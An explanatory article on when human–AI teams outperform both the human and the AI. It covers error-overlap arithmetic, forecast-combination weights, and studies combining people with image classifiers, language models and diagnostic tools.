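# When human-AI teams outperform both the human and the AI

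## What it means for a team to beat both its members

A human–AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same case and produce one answer. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program that flags fractures, or a paid rater and a language model both check whether a chatbot's answer is true. Researchers speak of complementarity (some prefer "synergy") when the team's answers are more accurate than both the person's alone and the AI's alone. This may be possible because people and machines often fail on different cases, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how to achieve it. Some would combine judgements that the two make separately. Others would show the person the AI's work and let the person decide, or would leave the decision to whichever of the two is more accurate.

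Before weighing those views it helps to fix some terms, because studies that report a successful team often mean quite different things by success.

### Three yardsticks

The most common test compares people who have an AI's help with people who don't. If the helped people do better, the AI has augmented them. This test can be very easy to pass, because the person doesn't have to contribute anything. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%. If the person copies the AI's answer every time, their accuracy rises to 80%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes many of the reported successes to this situation, where the AI was more accurate than the people, so they only had to follow it. It is then unclear why a person should take part at all, except for legal and ethical reasons.

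A harder test, the test for complementarity, compares the team with its better member, whichever of the two is more accurate alone. In the example, the team has to be more than 80% accurate to pass. A researcher can only run this test after measuring the AI's accuracy by itself.

Most experiments don't measure how the AI performs alone, and a team that outperforms the human may still do worse than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and pool published experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show that the team beat both its members. In those 171, the team fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better member. That estimate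 is rough because, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, the 171 comparisons may come from unusual experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI.

A human–AI team might beat both its members mainly because it has two members, not because one is human and the other is an AI. Two doctors who pool their opinions often do better than one, and so do two programs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, therefore compared mixed pairs with pairs of the same kind. They had people and image classifiers label 4,800 images, many blurred by noise, and statistically merged each pair's labels and confidence ratings. They counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of humans and a pair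 of classifiers. Mixed pairs generally did well, because a person's scores and a classifier's were less correlated than those of two people or two classifiers. The exception was AlexNet, an old and comparatively weak classifier. A person paired with it did not always beat two people.

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, applied a similar standard to whole groups working on a creative task. Mixed groups outperformed both human-only and AI-only groups, and combining different AI systems reproduced only some of the benefit. The comparison with combined AI systems matters in practice because the alternative to hiring a person to check an AI is often to run a second AI.

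### Four outcomes for every case

If a human and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases with two possible answers, and the human is right on 70% and the AI on 80%, the human makes 300 errors and the AI makes 200. Each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, both are wrong, only the human is right, or only the AI is right.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two groups of cases in which the members disagree. The opportunity is the share of cases on which only the human is right, where using the human's answer would correct an AI error. The risk is the share on which only the AI is right, where using the human's answer would replace a correct one. The paper also defines oracle selection, an imaginary rule that takes a correct answer whenever either member has one. Nobody can build this rule because it needs the answer key,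 but it fails only when both members fail, so its accuracy is the ceiling for any method that chooses between the two answers.

If the two sets of errors are independent, the human is wrong on 30% of the AI's 200 errors, the same rate as on other cases. Both then fail on 60 cases, and the human could correct the AI's other 140 errors. Oracle selection therefore reaches 94%, 14 percentage points above the better member's 80%.

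Errors are rarely independent, however. A blurred image is hard for everyone. The usual measure of the overlap is φ, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros, with a one for each error. It is 0 when errors are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same cases. Writing e_H for the human's error rate and e_M for the machine's:

P(both wrong) = e_H e_M + φ √( e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M) )

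The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. The correlation φ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here the covariance is the excess overlap, and a column with error rate e has standard deviation √(e(1 − e)), so multiplying φ by both standard deviations gives the excess. In the example, the product of the standard deviations is 0.183, so with φ = 0.4 the chance that both are wrong is 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.133.

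The opportunity is the AI's error rate minus the overlap, the risk is the human's error rate minus the overlap, and the ceiling is one minus the overlap.

| φ | Both right | Only the human right (opportunity) | Only the AI right (risk) | Both wrong | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 140 | 240 | 60 | 94.0% |
| 0.4 | 633 | 67 | 167 | 133 | 86.7% |
| 0.76 | 700 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 80.0% |

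A φ of 0.4 cuts the opportunity by about half, from 140 cases to 67. At about 0.76, the human is wrong wherever the AI is, so no method of choosing between their answers can beat the AI alone. These two error rates don't allow a larger φ, because the human makes 100 more errors than the AI, and at least that many must fall on cases the AI gets right. The human is still right 70% of the time in the bottom row, so accuracy alone does not show whether a second opinion is worth having.

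In general, oracle selection improves on the better member by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. In a real example, Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, and from groups of three human raters who voted. Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the human groups on 62.5%. Although these accuracies are close, Sonnet and the humans often disagreed. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, which puts the ceiling at 78.0%.

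The formula also shows why a pair of the same kind, such as two AIs, is hard for a human-AI team to beat. If the human in the example is replaced by a second AI that is also right on 80% of cases, and its errors correlate with the first AI's at φ = 0.6, both fail on 136 cases and the ceiling is 86.4%. That is almost the same ceiling as with the human, who was less accurate but whose errors were less correlated with the AI's (φ = 0.4). If the correlation between the two AIs were 0.5, their ceiling would be 88% and the second AI would be the better partner, because its higher accuracy would more than make up for its more correlated errors.

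*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that in settings such as medical diagnosis the benchmark should be the oracle, so that a team counts as complementary only if it beats the best available answer case by case. In one example, the better member has an average loss of 2 and the team has an average loss of 1, although on every case one of the members had an answer with a loss of 0. The team is complementary by the usual definition but not by Ferrario's, because choosing the better answer on each case would have reduced its loss to 0.

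He also proves that a rule which only picks one of the members' answers can never beat this benchmark, because the chosen answer can't be better than the best one on offer. Teams making numerical estimates can beat it, because they can produce an answer that neither member gave. If the truth is 100 and the members say 90 and 110, their average is exactly right. The case-by-case benchmark seems too strict as a definition of complementarity, since a team that picks perfectly and far outperforms both its members still wouldn't qualify. It is very helpful, though, as a measure of what a team leaves unused.

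### Why a high ceiling is not enough

In the φ = 0.4 row of the table, the ceiling is 86.7%, almost seven points above the AI's accuracy. The human and the AI disagree on about 234 cases, and the AI is right on about 167 of those, or 71%. A selection rule therefore has to be right on more than 71% of disagreements for the team to beat the AI. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give the team an accuracy of 75%, halfway between the two members and five points below the AI alone.

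Independent errors lower the bar only to 63%, and a wider gap in accuracy raises it sharply. If the AI were right on 95% of cases, the human still right on 70%, and their errors independent, the AI would be right on 89% of disagreements. In 1,000 cases, the human could correct 35 of the AI's 50 errors but would also be wrong on 285 cases that the AI got right.

An equivalent condition is easier to use if we treat the AI's answer as the default and look only at the cases where the team overrides it in favour of the human's. Each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken one removes one. If the team overrides the AI 60 times, 40 times rightly and 20 times wrongly, it has a net gain of 20 right answers and reaches 82%. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the AI is the better member and the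 team keeps the answers its members agree on, the team beats both members exactly when more than half of its overrides are right. If the human is the better member, the same holds for the cases where the team takes the AI's answer over the human's.

Campagner and colleagues tested the condition on seven sets of clinical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. Teams beat both members in three of the seven. In one of the failures, doctors rated short endoscopy videos for bleeding with advice from a simulated AI. By the researchers' counts, the doctors' first answers were right 73% of the time and the AI's 83%, and at least one of the two was right in 93% of judgements. The final decisions were right 78% of the time, so the AI augmented the doctors, but the team did worse than the AI alone. In 1,059 judgements, the doctors kept their own answer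 although the AI disagreed. They were right in 410 of these, or 39%, well under the half they needed.

Campagner and colleagues read failures like this one as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. The counts for this study better fit the explanation that doctors too rarely let the AI correct them. The doctors corrected the AI often enough, sticking to the right answer in 85% of the cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. The heavy losses came from the 1,025 judgements on which the doctor had been wrong and the AI right. In 649 of these, the doctor kept the wrong answer.

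In a study of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips with a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone were more accurate than the AI, at 77% against 73%, and their final decisions reached 80%. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right to do so about 60% of the time, which produced a net gain of 287 correct judgements out of 10,580. A further net gain of 72 came from cases where an endoscopist abandoned an answer that the AI had agreed with. No rule for selecting between the two answers could have produced this gain, because both answers were the same. The oracle-selection ceiling applies only to choosing between the answers, so a person who looks again can occasionally exceed it.

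### Calibration and discrimination

A team that doesn't know the correct answer needs another way to decide which member to believe, and the obvious one is to compare how confident they are. Confidence can be a good or bad guide in two separate ways.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If an AI gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident.

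Discrimination means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination. Suppose a person gives three right answers with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

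Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. If the AI in the running example attached 80% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 800 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Using that confidence to pick 200 cases for the human would amount to picking at random, and the team would score 78%, below the AI alone. Suppose instead that the AI attaches 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because the answers at 95% are never right, but it discriminates perfectly. Sending the human every answer below 97% would hand over exactly the 200 errors. With φ = 0.4, the human would get 67 of them right, and the team would reach the ceiling of 86.7%.

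Calibration matters more when a rule compares two members' confidence directly. Suppose a human reports 95% confidence on a set of cases but is right on 75% of them, while an AI reports 85% and is right on 85%. A rule that takes the more confident answer would always pick the human and score ten percentage points lower than the AI alone on those cases. Rescaling the human's confidence to match their accuracy would fix the comparison. It would not help the human tell right answers from wrong ones, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the AUROC.

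### Cost and future reliability

These calculations require knowing which answers were right, so they can only be done afterward. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) collects the objections to treating such a score as the goal of human–AI work. A doctor can't compute it while seeing a patient, and if the right answer were available, nobody would need the AI. The score describes results on one dataset, which may not hold for a new version of the AI or a different mix of cases. Because it is purely relative, two poor judges can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together, even if they still do poorly. A good average can also hide a subgroup of patients for whom the team does worse. Reporting only whether the team achieved complementarity leaves out how large the gain was and how much work it took.

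Ferrario and colleagues reply by drawing on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this account, we should evaluate the whole procedure by which a person and an AI reach an answer, and past complementarity is one piece of evidence that the procedure is reliable. It isn't necessary evidence, because a person who defers to a perfect AI is following a reliable procedure even though no team can beat that AI. It isn't sufficient either, as the two poor judges show. Ferrario and colleagues want it used alongside other evidence, such as validation on outside data, training for the people involved, and monitoring after each update.

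This seems right within its limits, but most of the objection about the future remains. A track record supports the next decision only while the people, the AI and the cases stay roughly the same, and AI systems change often. The record may also be small. The rule that led to 40 good overrides and 20 bad ones in 1,000 cases would lead to about 8 good and 4 bad in a study of 200, and luck could easily produce that difference.

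They are more concrete about cost. They define net gain as the team's improvement over the better member minus λ times the cost of the interaction. The cost might be minutes of staff time, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution will accept. Suppose the team that reached 82% spent an extra minute on each of its 1,000 cases and avoided 20 errors, which is 50 minutes per error avoided. A hospital willing to spend up to 100 minutes to prevent one error would set λ at 0.01 errors per minute and calculate a net gain of 10 errors. A hospital willing to spend no more than 30 minutes would calculate a net loss of about 13 errors from the same results.

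Their example is a forensic examiner called Clarice, who compares voices in recorded calls with a speaker recognition tool. Under the conditions the tool was tested in, both are accurate and they usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Every extra round of checking takes up scarce expert time, and Clarice must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination while other cases wait. Her laboratory pursues the small gain only when it takes little extra work.

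## The case for combining separate judgements

When a person and an AI fail on different cases, the simplest way to use both is to have each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, then combine the two answers with a formula chosen in advance. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, part of the error cancels. Nobody has to decide case by case which one to believe, and the AI's mistakes can't influence the person's judgement.

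Forecasters have combined separate forecasts for decades. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and found "virtually unanimous" results that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from people or from statistical models. This follows partly from arithmetic, because the mean squared error of two averaged forecasts can never exceed the average of their separate mean squared errors. Beating the better of the two forecasts is harder, and depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

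### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

Bates and Granger worked out when a combination of two forecasts outperforms both in a 1969 article that many forecasters regard as the founding article of the field. Their example combined two statistical forecasts of the passenger miles flown in 1953, but the result applies equally to forecasts from a person and an AI.

Suppose both estimate a number, such as next week's hospital admissions, and neither is biased, so their errors average zero. The human's errors have standard deviation σ_H, the AI's have σ_M, and the correlation between them is ρ. (This ρ does for the sizes of errors what φ does for right and wrong answers.) If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

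V(w) = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_M² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_M

The first two terms are the members' own errors, and squaring the weights shrinks them. At equal weights, each member contributes only a quarter of its error variance. The third term is the penalty for erring in the same direction. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the human:

w* = (σ_M² − ρσ_Hσ_M) / (σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M)

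The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The sign of w* therefore depends on the numerator. A human who is less accurate than the AI deserves positive weight only if ρ is below σ_M/σ_H. Putting w* back into the first formula gives the smallest error variance that a weighted average can reach:

V* = σ_H²σ_M²(1 − ρ²) / (σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M)

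For example, let σ_H = 3 and σ_M = 2. The human's error variance is then 9 and the AI's is 4, so a combination must have an error variance below 4 to beat both.

| ρ | Best weight on the human | Error variance, best combination | Error variance, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |

Combining an AI's judgement with that of a human whose error variance is more than double the AI's can still reduce error variance by 31% compared with the AI alone, if their errors are uncorrelated. The reduction falls to 4% at a correlation of 0.5 and disappears at 0.67. Combining can therefore help even when the errors are somewhat correlated, but the wider the gap in accuracy, the lower the correlation must be.

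When ρ is above 0.67, the formula gives the human's estimate a negative weight. This makes sense if the human tends to make the same errors as the AI, only larger, because when the human's estimate is higher than the AI's, both are probably too high. At ρ = 0.9, using the negative weight would cut the error variance to 3.11. But this would require a very reliable estimate of ρ, so in practice it is usually safer to leave the human's estimate out.

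### Where the weights come from

The formula's three quantities have to be estimated from past cases, and the estimates will be off. How much this matters depends on ρ. The error variance is a parabola in w, so any weight between zero and twice the best one beats the AI alone. At ρ = 0 that range runs from 0 to 0.62, wide enough to include the plain average. At ρ = 0.5 it stops at 0.29, so the plain average does worse than the AI.

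Estimated weights have a poor record in forecasting. Clemen describes a study by Newbold and Granger in which weights based on estimated correlations performed badly, and a later study by Winkler and Makridakis that confirmed the result. In a competition on 1,001 economic time series, the plain average beat the other combining method that the organisers tried. Elliott points out that Bates and Granger had already noticed how well plain averages do. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle and are still working on it. Combinations with supposedly optimal weights often do poorly on new data, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes them competitive there.

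A simple average of the human's and the AI's estimates is a good default for a hospital when the two are about equally accurate, but in the example it is less accurate than the AI alone at any ρ above 0.25. A compromise is to set the weights by accuracy and ignore the correlation. The human's estimate then gets a weight of 0.31, which is ideal if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.5, the error variance is 4.05, about 1% worse than using the AI alone. Setting these weights still requires a record of each member's accuracy, which nobody has for an AI of unknown quality.

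### How much a group of similar experts is worth

The same arithmetic explains why one person might be worth more than several additional AIs. If J equally accurate experts have errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. The average of n independent experts would have σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

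n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this result and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more experts hardly helps, because n cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.67. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

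Correlations of this size seem common. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60. They also cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These correlations are between experts' estimates. Two good forecasters will give similar estimates partly because both are close to the truth, so their errors could be less correlated than their estimates. Still, experts often learn from the same teachers and look at the same data, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

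Broomell and Budescu also discuss Hogarth's 1978 result that a new expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can improve the group's judgement more than the most accurate expert available. Suppose an organisation has one AI with an error variance of 4 and can add equally accurate AIs whose errors correlate at 0.7. A second AI reduces the error variance to 3.4, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 2.8. Adding a single human instead, with an error variance of 9 but errors uncorrelated with the AI's, reduces it to 2.77.

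A person's errors are probably at least somewhat correlated with an AI's. If the correlation were 0.3, the human and the AI would reach 3.49, slightly worse than two AIs. The two pairs would perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.26. An organisation choosing between adding a person and adding a second AI therefore has to measure how correlated each one's errors are with the first AI's, because a modest difference can change which option is better.

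### From numbers to labels

Labels such as "bear" and "dog" can't be averaged the way numbers can, so Steyvers and colleagues combine scores that they assume lie behind the labels.

In their model, each member gives a score to every possible label for an image. The correct label tends to score higher than the wrong ones, and the average gap, measured in standard deviations, is the member's ability (d_H for the human and d_M for the machine). For any given label, the human's and the machine's scores come from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ_HM. If this correlation is high, a blurred bear that looks like a dog to the person will usually also get a high dog score from the machine.

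The model then connects these scores to what researchers can observe. An image classifier outputs a probability for every label, which reveals its scores directly. A person gives one label and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The model assumes that the person chooses the label with the highest score, with a little noise, and that their confidence rating roughly reflects that score. It estimates from the data where "low" ends and "medium" begins, so a person's "high" doesn't have to match a classifier's 90%.

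The researchers estimate the abilities, the correlation and the cut-offs between ratings by fitting the model to images whose correct labels they know. For a new image, the model uses the person's label and confidence and the classifier's probabilities to calculate how likely each label is to be correct. The most likely label is the team's answer. The same procedure can combine two people or two classifiers. Each person had labelled only a few of the images, so the model uses one set of values for all people and can't give more weight to the more skilled ones.

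Steyvers and colleagues prove that the accuracy of any such pair is:

A = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) f(x − r) dx

L is the number of possible labels, f is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose the pair's combined score for the correct label is x. The pair answers correctly if all L − 1 wrong labels score lower, which has probability Φ(x)^(L−1). The integral averages this probability over the values that the correct label's score might take, which centre on r. A larger r means higher accuracy, so r is effectively the ability of the pair. For the three kinds of pair, it follows from:

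r_HH² = 2d_H² / (1 + ρ_HH)

r_MM² = 2d_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)

r_HM² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)

The mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers exactly when r_HM is greater than both r_HH and r_MM. This is a stricter test than beating the better member, because in the model a pair is never less able than either of its members. As in Bates and Granger, if the human is the weaker member, the human's scores stop adding anything when ρ_HM reaches d_H/d_M.

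For example, if every member has an ability of 1 and there are only two labels, each is right 76% of the time alone. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers in their theoretical predictions. With those correlations, two classifiers together would be right 77.8% of the time, two people 78.4%, and a person with a classifier 80.7%.

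With those correlations, even a somewhat weaker person, who is right 70% of the time alone, would be a better partner for the classifier than a second classifier that is right 76% of the time. At 69%, the advantage almost disappears. If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the classifier's, the person's accuracy could fall to about 61% before the advantage disappeared.

### The image experiment

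Steyvers and colleagues made their 4,800 images by adding four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of object. They collected about 29,000 labels with confidence ratings from 145 people. The classifiers were five well-known neural networks, which the researchers retrained on the noisy images to varying degrees.

The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a classifier, around 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers. The researchers then made 320 comparisons across noise levels, amounts of retraining and pairs of classifiers. Mixed pairs beat both human pairs and classifier pairs only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. This limitation matches the theory well, because the model predicts that a large enough gap in accuracy would make the mixed pair lose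 even with a correlation of zero.

The experiment also tested which information the formula needs. The table gives the accuracy of mixed pairs, averaged over the five classifiers. The "error model" in the last row corrects for mistakes that a member tends to make with particular labels.

| Information used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
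| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both kinds of confidence and the error model | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the noisiest images, asking people how confident they were added 5.0 percentage points when the formula otherwise had only labels. It added 1.5 points when the formula already had the classifier's confidence, and 1.0 when it had the error model as well. On the clearest images, the gains were all below one point. The classifier's confidence helped more than the person's, probably because it covered all 16 labels while the person rated only one. Steyvers and colleagues recommend collecting confidence ratings as a simple way to improve a team. The advice seems sound even where the gain is small, since a rating takes a person only a moment.

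### A simpler formula for neuroscientists and language models

The Bayesian model is slow to run and hard to extend to teams of more than two members. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur.

For a question with two options, each member contributes one number. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign shows which option the member chose. If x_H is the human's number and x_M the AI's, the probability that the first option is correct is:

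p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M))

The regression learns the weights β from questions with known answers. A member who is often right, and more often right when confident, gets a large weight. Suppose β_H = 1, β_M = 2 and β₀ = 0. If the human chooses the first option with confidence 0.9 and the AI chooses the second with confidence 0.3, the sum is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The probability of the first option is then 57%, so the team sides with the human. If the AI's confidence were 0.6, the sum would be −0.3 and the team would side with the AI. The team can therefore side with the less reliable member, but only when that member is much more confident than the other. Each additional member adds another term to the sum.

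Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on BrainBench, a set of questions about the results of neuroscience studies. Each question shows two versions of an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the published one and one with altered results, such as a decrease changed to an increase. The task is to pick the published version. The researchers used 100 questions and 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts, who also rated their confidence on a slider. The AI team members were three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the text was easier for the model to predict, and used the difference in perplexity as its confidence.

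All three models were more accurate than the experts, who were right about 70% of the time. But the experts' accuracy rose with their confidence, from 63% on low-confidence answers to 67% on moderate-confidence answers and 82% on high-confidence ones. People and models also found different questions hard. Adding a human improved every team, whether it had one, two or three models.

Adding a human no longer reliably helped when Yáñez and colleagues set every confidence score to 1, so that only the choices counted. But removing confidence made no difference to teams of people and classifiers on the noisiest images from the earlier experiment. Steyvers and colleagues had found a benefit from confidence in the same data, so its value seems to depend on both the formula and the task. The logistic formula also did better than the Bayesian model on the neuroscience questions for the three pairings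 of a human with one language model. It took seconds to run, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the claim that a human always helps. First, Yáñez and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions that favoured it. They picked questions on which the gap between experts and models was relatively small, and left out the best available models, because a far superior teammate might make the human useless. Second, the statistical evidence is weaker than their p-value of below 0.0001 suggests. The test appears to treat each team as a separate data point, but all the teams answered the same 100 questions and every mixed team drew on the same experts, so the result could be less stable with new questions or different experts.

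### Diagnoses with thousands of possible answers

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test in a practical field. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had already submitted 40,762 answers to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

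Two doctors may describe the same disease in different words, so the researchers first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. They then ranked the diagnoses by total score. A member's first choice earns that member's full weight, the second choice half of it, the third choice a third, and so on. Suppose a language model has a weight of 1.5 and lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second, while a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and pulmonary embolism scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the team ranks the doctor's diagnosis first.

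The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the teams on the rest. Their method gives a member more credit for a correct answer when other members are wrong. In a team of two, a member gains weight only on cases that the other member gets wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

One doctor combined with one language model did better than either alone. This held even though four of the five models outperformed the average doctor, and all five models together outscored 85% of the doctors on the cases those doctors had solved. Larger mixed groups did even better. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

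The overlap in errors explains much of this. The model with the fewest misses left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% of those, so the opportunity was about 10% of all cases. Doctors left the correct diagnosis out in 49% of cases, and the same model had listed it in about half of those, so the risk was 25%. These figures imply a φ of about 0.3, well below the level at which the doctor would have nothing to add. The format probably accounts for part of the doctors' high miss rate, because a doctor could name just one diagnosis while the models always named five.

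Lists also make it easier for the less accurate member to help. When a team must give a single answer, taking the doctor's answer means discarding the AI's, so the team gains only if the doctor is right more often than the AI in the cases where it does this. In a list of five, the doctor's first choice may replace only the AI's fifth, which is unlikely to be correct. Zöller and colleagues also report gains for the single top-ranked diagnosis, where this advantage is absent.

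Another advantage of open-ended questions is that wrong answers can differ. If two members both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer, and no formula can distinguish that from agreement on the truth. The vocabulary in this study contains more than 83,000 disorders, which leaves many possible wrong answers. A doctor and a model named the same disease first less often when both were wrong than they did across all cases. Correct diagnoses received points from several members, while the points for wrong ones were spread across different diseases. Language models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, so a group of only models benefits less.

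Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, which would leave out many of the common, straightforward ones. Every case was also a written summary with the relevant information already collected. Human judgements also cost money. To save doctors' time, the researchers suggest consulting a second doctor only when the first is unsure or disagrees with the AI.

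### What happens as the AI improves

None of these three experiments used a model released after early 2024, and current models are far more capable. The accuracy figures are now mostly outdated, and the gains from combining judgements may not carry over to newer models. In the clinical study, adding a doctor helped the best model least and the worst model most.

The benefit of combining judgements can shrink quickly as the AI improves. In the example with σ_H = 3 and σ_M = 2, the best combination reduces the AI's error variance by 13% at a correlation of 0.3. If the AI's typical error then halves, so that σ_M = 1, and nothing else changes, the best weight on the human falls to about 1% and the reduction to about 0.1%. The human would then be worth including only if the correlation were much lower. With uncorrelated errors, the reduction would still be 10%.

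## The case for having people decide with AI assistance

A formula that combines separate human and AI judgements usually uses only each member's answer and perhaps a confidence rating. It can't use the reasons behind the answers, and neither member gets a chance to reconsider. Supporters of AI assistance would instead show a person the AI's work and let them make the final decision.

Advocates of having people decide with AI assistance give three main reasons. People often have information that the AI lacks. Seeing the AI's evidence or criticism may lead a person to a correct answer that neither would have reached alone. And someone has to be accountable for the decision, which could justify keeping a person in charge even if the team is no more accurate than the AI.

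### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace complementarity to differences in information and in capability. Either member of the team may have information the other lacks. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical records, while a program may have only the pixels of the X-ray, and a driving assistant can use laser measurements that the driver can't see. The two differ in capability when they have the same information but process it differently. People can learn a task from a few examples, while an AI can detect variations in data that are too small for a person to notice.

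Hemmer and colleagues note that a team can gain by reaching a correct answer that neither member gave, as well as by choosing well between its members' answers. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour where the AI finds no cancer. If the radiologist sees which part of the scan led to the AI's result and considers it alongside the patient's history, they may correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

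To test the effect of extra information, the researchers had 101 people estimate the listing prices of 15 houses. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The AI used each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
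|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With photographs, assisted participants outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, and their average error was 9% below the AI's. Without photographs, assisted participants had a small advantage over the AI that could easily be due to chance. Participants with photographs also made better use of the AI's advice, although people who know something the AI doesn't might be expected to dismiss it. They achieved 45% of the improvement available from correcting the AI with their own first estimates, compared with 34% for participants without photographs.

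This information gap existed only because the researchers withheld the photographs from the AI. Many current models can analyse photographs, so an organisation could close the gap by giving the AI the photographs. The argument is stronger for information that is hard to record, such as a patient's manner during a consultation. Even then, people may not use the information well. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), prompts to think about what the model couldn't observe changed how people used its output, but the effects on their accuracy were mixed.

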